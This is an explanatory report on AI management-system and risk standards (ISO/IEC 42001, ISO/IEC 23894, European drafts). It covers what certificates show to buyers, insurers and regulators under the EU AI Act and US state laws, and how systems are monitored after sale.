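The best count comes from the ISO Survey's annual tally of management-system certificates. The 2025 edition was the first to include ISO/IEC 42001, according to *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), an October announcement by Global ACI, which now coordinates accreditation internationally. The survey counted more than 3.28 million accredited certificates of all kinds that were valid on 31 December 2025. About 2.95 million of these were for the three largest standards, which cover quality, the environment and workplace safety.

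That leaves roughly 330,000 for all the other standards in the survey, including the much older one on information security, so ISO/IEC 42001 can account for only a small part of the total. The survey excludes unaccredited certificates and any issued in 2026. By contrast, 26% of organisations in a BSI survey of business leaders reported taking steps to align with the standard, but a company can do that by reading the standard and rewriting a policy, without being audited.

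Some of the largest AI companies hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced an accredited certificate in November 2024 covering "Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract, and Amazon Transcribe". Customers could not assume that it covered other AWS AI services. AWS completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. Google Cloud and Microsoft have also announced certificates.

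Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, received its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. The AI Governance Handbook calls this the first such certification, but AWS had announced its own two months earlier. The handbook also names IBM's Granite models, the automation company UiPath and Singapore's Changi Airport as certified. In Granite's case, the certificate belongs to the organisation that manages the models, not to the models themselves.

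Professional-services firms have since been certified too. KPMG (2025) announced on 31 December 2025 that KPMG International had become the first international entity of the "Big Four" accounting networks to obtain a certificate, after member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States. Certificates also cover newer kinds of AI. In September 2026, Loyalty Juggernaut (2026), which makes customer-loyalty software, announced that BSI had certified the management system for its portfolio of AI agents.

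Two certificate holders resemble the invented CV company. One is Dynascale, an Isle of Man technology group that sells AI and workforce-management software to employers. In July 2026, Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) reported that the group had passed a combined audit for AI and information security with no nonconformities, meaning the auditors found no unmet requirement in the evidence they examined.

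The other is G-P, an American company that helps employers hire staff abroad. G-P (2026) described its certificate as "Setting the Global Standard for Trust and Ethical AI in Global Employment" in the headline of its June 2026 announcement. That is a large claim to base on a management-system certificate. An employer considering G-P's software would learn more from the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability, and would still need to ask for test results.

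## What does ISO/IEC 23894 add, and why is there no certificate for it?

To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the CV company has to assess the risks of its AI work, but it can choose its own method. ISO/IEC 23894 offers one. ISO and IEC published it in February 2023, ten months before ISO/IEC 42001. It contains only recommendations, so a company can follow it but cannot get a certificate for it.

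### ISO 31000, adapted to AI

ISO 31000 is a guide to risk management for any kind of organisation. It consists of principles, a framework for building risk management into how an organisation runs, and a process for dealing with particular risks. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) has the same structure and adds advice on AI at the relevant points.

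Some parts of ISO/IEC 23894 add nothing to ISO 31000:2018. For three of the eight principles, the entry is "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018", and the clause on integrating risk management into the organisation is a single sentence referring to the older standard. The CV company would therefore need both documents.

Other parts of the standard give the company more guidance. It should consult people outside the firm, who can help define fairness and spot applicants whose CVs look unlike most of the training data. It should track how employers use the tool and, if contracts prevent this, take that gap into account. It should also consider whether a tool that keeps learning could break a guarantee the company has given a customer.

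Managers should also consider issuing statements about their commitment to managing AI risk, to increase confidence in the company. Such a statement is easy to make, so a buyer should not give it much weight.

### From context to records

Suppose the CV company wants to know whether its tool treats applicants with foreign degrees fairly. It begins by defining the *context*, which includes the product it is examining, where it sells the product, and which laws and customers matter there. It also sets its criteria for acceptable risk, as ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

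The risk assessment has three steps. In *identification*, the company looks for what could go wrong and why. It might notice that the training data mention few foreign universities. In *analysis*, it estimates how likely the problem is and how serious its consequences would be. A test on old CVs might show that the tool ranks 6% of qualified applicants with foreign degrees too low, compared with 2% of other qualified applicants. In *evaluation*, the company compares this result with its criteria and decides whether to act.

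If the company acts, it chooses a *treatment*. Under ISO 31000, it can remove the cause, make the problem less likely, limit the consequences or give up the activity. It can also share the risk through a contract or insurance, or knowingly accept the risk. In this case, it might retrain the model on more foreign CVs. It then monitors whether the treatment works, records its decisions and reports them to managers. It continues to consult throughout the process.

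Annex A of ISO/IEC 23894 lists objectives that AI can affect, such as fairness, privacy and safety. Annex B lists sources of risk, such as a high level of automation or a lack of transparency. Annex C gives an example of how the risk management process fits the life cycle of an AI system, from the first idea to retirement.

The company can use the results in its ISO/IEC 42001 audit. That standard requires a risk assessment process that gives consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated, and a note refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for guidance. The company can check its list of risks for gaps against Annexes A and B of ISO/IEC 23894, and its treatment plan then helps it decide which controls it needs.

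### Why an auditor cannot certify it

The advice in ISO/IEC 23894 uses "should", so an auditor has no requirements to check. If the CV company has never spoken to a jobseeker, it has ignored a recommendation, but an auditor cannot record this as a failure to meet the standard. ISO likewise says companies cannot use ISO 31000 for certification, although auditors may find its guidance useful.

Someone else can turn the advice into a requirement. An employer could write into its contract that the CV company must consult jobseekers every year, and then check that it does. The company could also adopt the ISO/IEC 23894 process as its own written procedure. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would then check whether staff follow it, but the certificate would still be for ISO/IEC 42001. If a supplier claims to be "certified to ISO/IEC 23894", a buyer should ask what the certificate covers, because it may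 only show that an employee completed a training course.

A new edition could introduce requirements, but there is no sign of one. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists the 2023 edition as the most current. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet published in Luxembourg in July, lists the international committee's main projects. These include a planned guide to the risks of generative AI, but no revision of ISO/IEC 23894. The list is selective, so there could still be an early proposal for a revision. ISO normally reviews its standards at least every five years, so this one would be due for review by 2028.

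### Two meanings of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be good or bad. In this sense, an unexpected rise in sales and a lawsuit are both risks for the CV company.

Like the draft of EN 18286, the AI Act defines risk more narrowly, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), a set of slides, traces this definition to EU product law and to ISO's own guide for writing safety standards. Article 9 applies it to harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

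Both definitions are useful. A company's directors have to think about sales and lawsuits, while a safety engineer needs to know who could get hurt. ISO/IEC acknowledges in a note that standards define "risk" differently and that this "can often cause confusion". The confusion matters most when a company uses one list of risks for both purposes.

### One register, two rankings

A *risk register* is a list of risks with an estimate of how likely and how serious each one is. Suppose the CV company's register has two entries. The first is that the tool wrongly rejects about 800 qualified applicants every year. Few of them find out, and employers fill the jobs anyway, so the company loses only about 20,000 euros a year in complaints and discounts. The second is a two-day outage, which the company estimates has a one in four chance of happening each year. An outage would cost the company 300,000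 euros in refunds, but employers would extend their deadlines, so no applicant would lose a chance at a job.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Cost to the company | Expected yearly cost | Applicants harmed | Rank by cost | Rank by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections | Almost certain | €20,000 | €20,000 | 800 | 2 | 1 |
| Outage | 1 in 4 | €300,000 | €75,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If the company ranks the risks by their cost to the business, the outage comes first, as it would at any probability above one in 15. Ranking them by harm to people puts the wrongful rejections first, and the outage hardly belongs on the list.

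The ranking affects how the company spends its money. Suppose it has 50,000 euros, enough for either a backup system or better training data. The backup system would cut the chance of an outage from one in four to one in 20, saving an expected 60,000 euros a year. The new data would halve the number of wrongful rejections, sparing 400 applicants but saving the company only 10,000 euros. The company should buy the backup system by the first criterion and the data by the second.

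ISO/IEC 23894 allows the company to consider the applicants. It covers risks to individuals and societies as well as to the organisation, and its guidance on analysis separates the consequences for each. If the company made fairness one of its objectives, as Annex A suggests, the 800 rejections would count as an effect on its objectives.

But the company decides how much they count. If it values each wrongful rejection at 10 euros, the total for rejections rises to 28,000 euros a year and the outage still ranks first. At 100 euros, the total is 100,000 euros and the rejections rank first. The order changes at about 69 euros per applicant. ISO/IEC 23894 gives no figure, so the company could follow its advice with either value.

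A defender of the ISO approach could reply that harming people is usually bad for business, so a careful risk manager would allow for it. If the 800 applicants sued or the press reported their story, it would soon cost the company more than an outage. This argument works well when victims know what happened to them. The X-ray company, for instance, could face claims from patients whose tumours its software missed. But the argument works poorly for the CV tool because rejected applicants can rarely detect its mistakes.

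Under the AI Act, a mistake at this stage can lead to mistakes elsewhere in a provider's work. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, describes the risk management system as a "backbone" for the Act's other requirements, because it helps a provider decide how much human oversight is "effective" and which properties of its data are "appropriate". If the CV company gives wrongful rejections a low priority, it may also do less to test its data or help recruiters notice errors.

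### What Article 9 does differently

Under Article 9, the assessment must include the 800 rejections, whatever they cost the company, because they may involve discrimination. It need not include the CV tool's outage if the outage harms nobody. An outage of the X-ray software could delay a diagnosis, so its provider would have to include it.

Article 9 also sets an order of preference for dealing with risks. The provider must first eliminate or reduce them through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then, where appropriate, control the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training. For example, if the CV company could fix the model, it could not just put a warning in the manual instead.

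Insurance is the clearest example of the difference. If the CV company insures itself against discrimination claims, it has treated a risk in the ISO 31000 sense, because a lawsuit would now cost it less. But the applicants are no better off, and Article 9 does not include insurance among its measures.

### The Joint Research Centre's assessment

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house research service, examined whether international standards could support the Act. In *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) found that the standards then under consideration partly covered the Act's requirements, and they expected planned European standards to fill many of the gaps.

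A year later, Soler Garrido presented a more specific assessment of ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001. His part of the European Commission slides lists four problems:

- Their objectives and terms, including the definition of risk, differ from those of the Act.
- They concentrate on the organisation and pay limited attention to the product.
- They contain much guidance and few requirements.
- They leave gaps in the technical coverage of the Act's requirements.

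The third criticism applies more strongly to ISO/IEC 23894, since ISO/IEC 42001 does have requirements that an auditor can check.

The JRC's 2024 policy brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, goes further and concludes that managing risks to an organisation's objectives is fundamentally different from addressing risks to individuals, and that documents containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance, so it could not serve as the Act's risk standard even if ISO and IEC changed its definition of risk.

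The brief gives its authors' views, not necessarily the Commission's, but the European standards committee, JTC 21, reached a similar conclusion. According to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), the committee declined to develop its risk standard jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context". The definition of risk had also caused difficulties during drafting. Later that year, ETUC reported that the Commission was resolving this by putting the Act's definition into its amended request for standards.

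ISO/IEC 23894 can still be a good guide to business risk. CEN and CENELEC have adopted it unchanged as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024, listed in iTeh's catalogue as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024). The "EN" prefix does not give it legal force under the Act, because the Commission has not cited it in the Official Journal. The committee has also been considering ISO/IEC 42001 for adoption as a European standard, and ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) notes that it is not meant to become a harmonised standard either.

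### The European draft, prEN 18228

JTC 21's May 2026 draft for Article 9, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), states in its scope that it "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It covers the same kinds of harm as Article 9, so damage to property counts only if it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

The draft follows the methods of product safety and takes some of its terms from ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices, so the X-ray company would find much of it familiar. A provider traces how a *hazard*, a possible source of harm, could hurt someone. For the CV tool, the hazard might be old hiring data in which few people with foreign degrees got jobs. The model learns to rank such applicants low, a recruiter reads only the top 50 CVs, and a qualified engineer misses an interview. With these steps set out, the company can see where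 it could intervene, for example by changing the data or by having recruiters read a sample of low-ranked CVs.

The draft also contains requirements, which an assessor could check. It has clauses on foreseeable misuse, testing, the order in which to apply risk controls, the overall risk that remains, and information gathered after sale. One annex covers fundamental rights, including how to decide when interfering with them is acceptable.

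CEN and CENELEC opened the public enquiry on 7 May 2026. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition of the draft, was open for comment until 11 November. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* lists a publication date of 30 March 2027, but that could slip. According to ETUC, the draft on quality management failed to win enough votes at the same stage and drew 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC adopted a revised version less than six months later.

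Even with a finished standard, the CV company may not know whether 800 wrongful rejections a year are too many. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The JRC did not expect a standard to prescribe specific measures for every system. The company would still choose its own limit, as it can under ISO/IEC 23894. But it could no longer treat the rejections as a small risk just because they cost it only 20,000 euros.

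## What weight do ISO certificates carry with regulators and buyers?

An employer considering buying the CV tool will probably receive an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the company, along with an information security certificate, a statement that the company follows US guidance on AI risk, and perhaps some test results. Together these make up an *assurance profile*, a chosen set of requirements, with the evidence and the assessor behind them, that the company offers as grounds for trust. The company usually decides what goes into it.

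### What each part of a profile shows

Two common parts of a profile are the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, and ISO/IEC 27001. The NIST framework is free and voluntary, and it divides AI risk management into four functions: *govern* (set policy and assign responsibility), *map* (understand the system's purpose and whom it affects), *measure* (test it) and *manage* (act on the results). NIST does not certify companies against it. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security, and companies can get an accredited certificate for it, as they can for ISO/IEC 42001.

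The CV company can combine these documents fairly easily. It can build its management system on ISO/IEC 42001, assess risks with the method in ISO/IEC 23894, take ideas for testing from NIST, and protect applicants' data under ISO/IEC 27001. NIST offers *crosswalks*, tables that match parts of its framework to clauses of the two AI standards, so the company can use one record for several purposes.

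| Part of the profile | Outside check | What a reader can infer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An auditor, with an accreditation body behind it if the certificate is accredited | Within the stated scope, the company has working procedures for AI risks, complaints and faults | How often the tool ranks qualified applicants too low |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | None | The company says it uses a recognised method for assessing risk | Which risks it found, and how much weight it gave to applicants |
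| NIST framework | Usually none | The company has compared its practices with the framework | How critical the comparison was |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | As for ISO/IEC 42001 | The company manages risks to the information it holds | Whether the rankings are accurate or fair |
| Test report on the tool | Depends on who ran the test | How one version performed on one set of CVs | How a later version would treat other applicants |

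An employer buying an AI tool will overestimate the evidence if it counts the documents. Suppose the vendor tested the tool for bias once. The ISO/IEC 42001 auditor sampled the record of that test, the risk register refers to it, and the vendor's comparison with the NIST framework lists it under "measure". The three documents then give the employer evidence of only one test, which the vendor ran itself.

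An insurer needs to estimate how often the tool will lead to a claim and how much each claim will cost. The ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is some evidence about the risk of stolen CVs. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate suggests that the company would notice a faulty update and withdraw it, which could limit a loss. If the company follows ISO/IEC 23894 or the NIST framework, the insurer should at least have a list of risks to ask about. But the insurer would still want test results, past complaints, and the limits on liability in the company's contracts.

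A regulator can use the same records to find out who approved a release and what they knew. This may not help the company, since a register that lists 800 wrongful rejections as a minor risk would be awkward evidence in a discrimination case. But Article 99 of the AI Act requires authorities to consider a company's technical and organisational measures when they set a fine, so a certificate could support a request for a smaller one, even though it does not show that the tool met the Act's requirements.

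### ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 and Article 17

Both standards deal with how a company runs its AI work, but a certificate for one does not necessarily meet most of the requirements of the other. The table compares them with the article of the AI Act that EN 18286 supports. The entries for EN 18286 are based on the October 2025 draft, part of which iTeh Standards offers as a preview, and details may differ in the final text.

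| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 | Article 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | How an organisation manages the AI it develops, supplies or uses | How a provider keeps its AI systems within the law | The same, for high-risk systems |
| Quality or risk | Risk is the effect of uncertainty, good or bad | Quality means fulfilling regulatory requirements, and risk means harm to people | Gives no definition of quality, but the system must ensure compliance with the Act |
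| Freedom to omit controls | The company may leave out Annex A controls if it gives reasons | The provider may choose its technical solution, but must meet every legal requirement that applies | The provider must cover all 13 listed aspects, in proportion to its size |
| Regulatory procedures | The company considers the laws that affect it | A compliance strategy, with clauses on identifying legal requirements and managing changes | A strategy covering conformity assessment and modifications, and procedures for dealing with authorities |
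| Link to the technical file | The company decides what documentation each group of readers needs | A clause on product documentation, in a system tied to particular AI products | Procedures for design, testing, data and records, which feed the file that Article 11 requires |
| Incident reporting | A plan for telling users about incidents | A clause on reporting serious incidents | A procedure for reporting serious incidents to authorities |
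| Legal effect under the Act | None of its own | Presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers, since the Commission has cited it | Binding |

Suppose the CV company leaves the control on communicating incidents out of its ISO/IEC 42001 system because its contracts with employers already cover this. An ISO auditor might accept that reason, but Article 17 would still require a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

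According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, ISO/IEC 42001 helps a company set up an AI management system, but its "goals and definitions are not aligned" with the quality management system that the Act requires. The JRC shared this view but thought a European standard could refer to some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001.

ISO/IEC 42001 could have gained some legal effect through a *normative reference* in a cited harmonised standard, because following the referenced document would then be part of following the standard. The committee avoided this in its draft of EN 18286, as adamleonsmith explains in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*. It instead put a table matching the clauses of the two standards in an informative annex. The CV company can use the table to find work it has already done, but the table does not extend the presumption of conformity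 to its certificate.

The company may still offer its ISO/IEC 42001 records as evidence, but adamleonsmith notes that it must then document how the standard's requirements connect to the law's.

### What a certificate holder still has to do

Suppose the CV company holds an accredited certificate whose scope includes the tool, and it wants to launch the tool in the EU after 2 December 2027. It still has to do the following:

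- Write a strategy for complying with the Act, including how it will decide whether an update needs a new assessment.
- Reassess its risks in terms of harm to applicants.
- Test the tool against limits it has set in advance, and write the technical file.
- Set up post-market monitoring and a procedure for reporting serious incidents.
- Carry out internal control, sign the declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark and register the tool in the EU database.

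A certified company can reuse its staff training, supplier agreements, data records and internal audits in the new system. A well-run one may mainly have to add the regulatory procedures and the product evidence, but a company that marked half of Annex A "not applicable" could still have most of the work to do.

The face-identification company can show its ISO audit reports to a notified body, but the notified body must still decide for itself whether the company meets Article 17. A better starting point for the X-ray company may be ISO 13485, the quality-management standard for medical devices. The draft of EN 18286 recommends building its requirements into the processes that device makers already have under that standard.

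Article 17(4) of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets a financial institution, such as a bank that develops its own credit-scoring system, meet most of the article's requirements by following the governance rules in EU financial-services law. The bank must still add the Act's risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. Holders of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate have no similar option. One reason to treat the two differently is that public supervisors enforce the financial-services rules, while a private auditor checks compliance with ISO/IEC 42001.

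### Colorado's lost safe harbour

A *safe harbour* protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Ohio passed one for data breaches in 2018, which gives a business a defence against certain lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the ISO/IEC 27000 family. Lawmakers in other states have since tried the same approach for AI.

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, which never took effect, included a defence for companies that found and corrected their own violations, if they also complied with a recognised risk management framework. The law named both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could have been useful evidence in court.

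Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), critics had called the first law too complex, and the AI company xAI had challenged it in federal court. The new law drops the requirements for risk management and impact assessments. GLACIS (2026), which sells AI compliance services, says it also drops the safe harbour based on NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Dropping the safe harbour makes sense, because a state has less reason to reward companies for following a risk framework once it no longer requires them to manage those risks.

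The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), focuses on what people are told about decisions that affect them. From 1 January 2027, the CV company must tell employers about the tool's intended uses, its known limitations and the kinds of data used to train it. An employer must notify applicants that it uses the tool and, if it rejects someone, explain in plain language within 30 days what part the tool played. The applicant can then ask for a review, to the extent commercially reasonable, by a trained person who has the authority to change the decision and does not simply defer to the ranking.

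In Colorado, then, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is now only a signal. A rejected applicant may well gain more from the new notices than from a certificate held by a company they have never heard of, although the notices rely on each applicant to act and will not reveal a pattern across thousands of rejections. The law largely does not apply to the other two invented systems, because it exempts FDA-regulated medical devices from most requirements and does not cover stadium entry.

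Before taking action, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected. This right lasts until 2030 and does not cover knowing or repeated violations. Certified and uncertified companies get the same 60 days, though a certified company with a good process for handling complaints might find it easier to meet the deadline.

Business groups want more certainty. In October 2026, the attorney general's office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind the office later, and asked for a twelve-month delay or a grace period. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January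 2027 as the duties' start date.

### Texas and California

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised framework. The Act names NIST's profile for generative AI and accepts other national or international frameworks for managing AI risk.

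The Act does not require a certificate, so the CV company would have to show what it did. ISO/IEC 23894 fits the description of a risk-management framework at least as well as ISO/IEC 42001 does. The company might therefore base its defence on ISO/IEC 23894, for which no certificate exists, and use its risk register and treatment plans as evidence. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would support the claim that staff had followed those plans.

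The defence is also less useful than it may appear, because the Act prohibits relatively little. A company breaks the Act's discrimination rule only if it develops or deploys AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. If a flaw in its training data made the CV tool rank women too low, the company would probably not need the defence, though it could still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

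On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that create a framework for independent organisations to verify AI systems and models, and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The registry must exist by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit".

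In such an audit, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the auditor looks at the controls and working methods that a company needs in order to meet its obligations under Californian law. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines much the same things, but for a voluntary certificate. That auditor may have to register if the client also uses the audit to show compliance with a California law. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

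### South Korea, the United Kingdom and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires public bodies to give priority consideration to verified or certified products when they buy *high-impact* AI. This category includes systems for hiring and some medical devices. A company must make an effort to have the safety and reliability of such a system verified or certified before offering it, but it does not have to obtain a certificate.

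A certificate therefore gives sellers an advantage in South Korea's public sector, and is otherwise a signal. The Act does not name ISO/IEC 42001, but it refers to the safety and reliability of AI, so a public hospital could reasonably prefer X-ray software with a product certificate to software whose maker has only a certified management system.

The United Kingdom has no general law requiring AI certificates. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, the government chose to start with the people who assess AI systems. It planned a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for AI assurance, and an £11 million fund for new methods. Starting there makes sense if few people yet know how to test AI systems well, because accreditation would then give official backing to weak methods. The government has also drafted a self-assessment tool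 for smaller firms, AI Management Essentials, which is based partly on ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework and does not lead to a certificate. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore serves as a voluntary signal in the UK, unless a buyer requires it.

Singapore has put more effort into testing. In 2022 its government launched AI Verify, a voluntary framework and software toolkit that combines questions about a company's processes with technical tests of the system for properties such as fairness and robustness. Crosswalks link it to the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, so a company can reuse its answers about processes.

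In a 2025 pilot, Singapore paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants had to work out what to test in each application, because they could not tell this from general benchmarks. AI Verify does not guarantee that a system is free from risk or bias, so its reports are also signals. But a report that includes fairness test results gives an employer some information about the product, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not.

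### Procurement and insurance

Private buyers can require a certificate even where the law does not. Many companies ask suppliers for ISO/IEC 27001 certification, and some have begun to ask for AI certificates too. Microsoft's data-protection programme for suppliers, for instance, treats ISO/IEC 42001 certification as evidence for certain suppliers of AI systems. For a small supplier, a large customer's requirement can have much the same effect as a law.

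Public buyers in the EU have less freedom to insist on a certificate. Under the 2014 procurement directive, an authority that requires a quality-assurance certificate must also accept an equivalent one. If a bidder could not get a certificate in time, through no fault of its own, the authority must accept other evidence, provided the bidder can prove that its measures meet the standard. This helps a start-up that has a well-tested tool but no certificate, if it can afford to prepare the evidence.

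An authority can also write its requirements into the contract. A group of public buyers supported by the Commission has published model clauses for purchasing high-risk AI, covering subjects such as risk management, data, human oversight and the buyer's right to audit. A city that used them to buy the CV tool would have an enforceable promise about the tool, which is worth more than a certificate if the tool fails. However, the city needs staff who can check whether the company is keeping its promise.

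Insurers that specialise in AI tend to assess the system itself. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered cover for poor AI performance since 2018 and examines how a model was tested before insuring it. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering liability cover with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025 and also assesses the model first. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links its insurance to its own standard for AI agents, which includes regular technical testing.

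Insurers lose money if they rely on weak evidence, so their choice of evidence is informative. A company that keeps good records is easier to insure, and a certificate may help it get a quote. It is hard to establish how much a certificate lowers the premium, because insurers rarely publish how they set their prices.

### Do certificates mislead buyers or save them work?

Critics of certification worry that buyers will read too much into a certificate. A recruitment manager who sees "ISO certified" beside "AI" may assume that somebody has tested the rankings and stop asking questions, even if everything on the supplier's website is true. The rule against putting the certification mark on a product does not prevent this mistake, because few buyers know the rule or what it implies. The employer could then end up less informed than if it had received no certificate and run its own trial.

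Supporters reply that buyers cannot investigate every supplier from scratch. Suppose 200 employers are considering the CV tool, and each would spend two days checking how the company handles complaints, data and training. Together they would spend 400 days, not counting the company's time. If one audit answers half of their questions, the employers save 200 days. The AIQI Consortium points out that the company must also spend substantial time preparing for an audit, but it does so once rather than for each employer.

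Sharing one audit achieves this saving but makes all 200 employers depend on the same sample. In the earlier example, an auditor who picked five of 24 versions at random had a 62% chance of missing both versions that had skipped the bias test. If ten employers each drew their own random sample of five, the chance that all ten would miss both versions is less than 1%. But few suppliers would give ten customers that much access. The realistic alternative is often a questionnaire that the supplier fills in itself, and a shared audit is better than that.

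If its scope covers the tool, a certificate can sensibly replace asking whether the certified company trains its staff and follows up complaints. It cannot replace a check of the tool's rankings, and buyers with nobody who knows the difference are the most likely to be misled. An employer that saves a day by accepting the certificate could use that day to run 300 of its own past applications through the tool, where data-protection law allows, and closely examine the qualified people it ranked near the bottom.

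## How are AI systems policed once they are in use?

An employer can try the CV tool on its past applicants before buying it, but will learn little from the trial about the version it will be using two years later. The AI Act therefore requires providers to keep monitoring their systems after sale, and gives public authorities powers to investigate systems and stop their use. An authority may be the first outside body to examine the CV tool.

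### What the provider must monitor and report

Article 72 requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring throughout a system's life so that they can check whether it still meets the Act's requirements (the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX* reproduces the original text). The monitoring data can come from deployers or other sources. Where relevant, providers must also study how their system interacts with other AI systems. The CV company might find that its tool favours CVs written with a chatbot.

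The original Act required the Commission to set a template for the monitoring plan through binding rules. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. That gives the CV company three months to use them before the high-risk rules apply to its tool.

A provider can notice faults that a single customer would overlook. Suppose the X-ray company's software now also marks rib fractures. It normally misses 10% of them, but it misses 20% on images from a new scanner. A hospital that images ten rib fractures a month with this scanner would expect two misses instead of one, but in any given month it would have a 38% chance of seeing no more than one. If 20 such hospitals sent their results to the company, the expected number of misses per month would rise from 20 to 40, which is much harder to overlook. This works only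 if radiologists catch the missed fractures and the hospitals pass the results on.

Article 73 adds a duty to report *serious incidents* to the authority in the country where they happened. The deadlines, from the copy of the Act in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Serious incident | Latest date for the report |
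|---|---|
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

A provider must report sooner if it has already established that its system probably caused the incident. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. Software companies often fix a fault within hours, so a careful provider would keep a copy of the faulty version.

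These deadlines depend on somebody noticing the incident. A hospital may learn of a missed fracture when the patient comes back in pain, but unlawful discrimination by the CV tool might show up only in statistics on thousands of applicants. A company that never compares results between groups may not find anything to report. Guidance could clarify when a provider should count as aware of such a pattern. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025, and the Commission issued a draft on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

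### What an authority can demand

Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, covers AI systems as well as products such as toys. It lets authorities demand documents, open investigations on their own initiative, inspect premises without warning and order a company to correct a fault. They can also obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. An authority could pose as an employer, for example, and send the CV tool 5,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex.

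According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, AI providers must also give authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, where relevant and necessary for the authorities' work. Authorities can access the data, carry out inspections and take samples remotely.

Source code is harder to obtain. An authority must make a reasoned request and must need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. These limits may seldom hinder an investigation of the CV tool, because the code that runs a trained model reveals little about which applicants the model ranks too low, and running the tool on chosen CVs would usually reveal more.

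### The X-ray software misses fractures

In March 2029, a hospital replaces its scanners. The X-ray software starts to miss more rib fractures, and in May a patient the hospital had sent home returns with a collapsed lung. The hospital tells the company the same day.

The company reports to the national authority for medical devices, mainly under the Medical Devices Regulation. That law has similar deadlines, normally 15 days, or 10 for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health. Article 73(10) of the AI Act requires a device maker to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law, so a missed fracture does not normally require a second report.

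The authority uses its powers under Article 74 to examine the company's test data and finds no images from the new scanner model. It asks for a test on 500 such images that contain fractures, and the software misses the fractures in 100 of them. The company warns every hospital with that scanner not to rely on the fracture marks and begins to retrain the AI model. The notified body may have to assess the new version before hospitals can use it.

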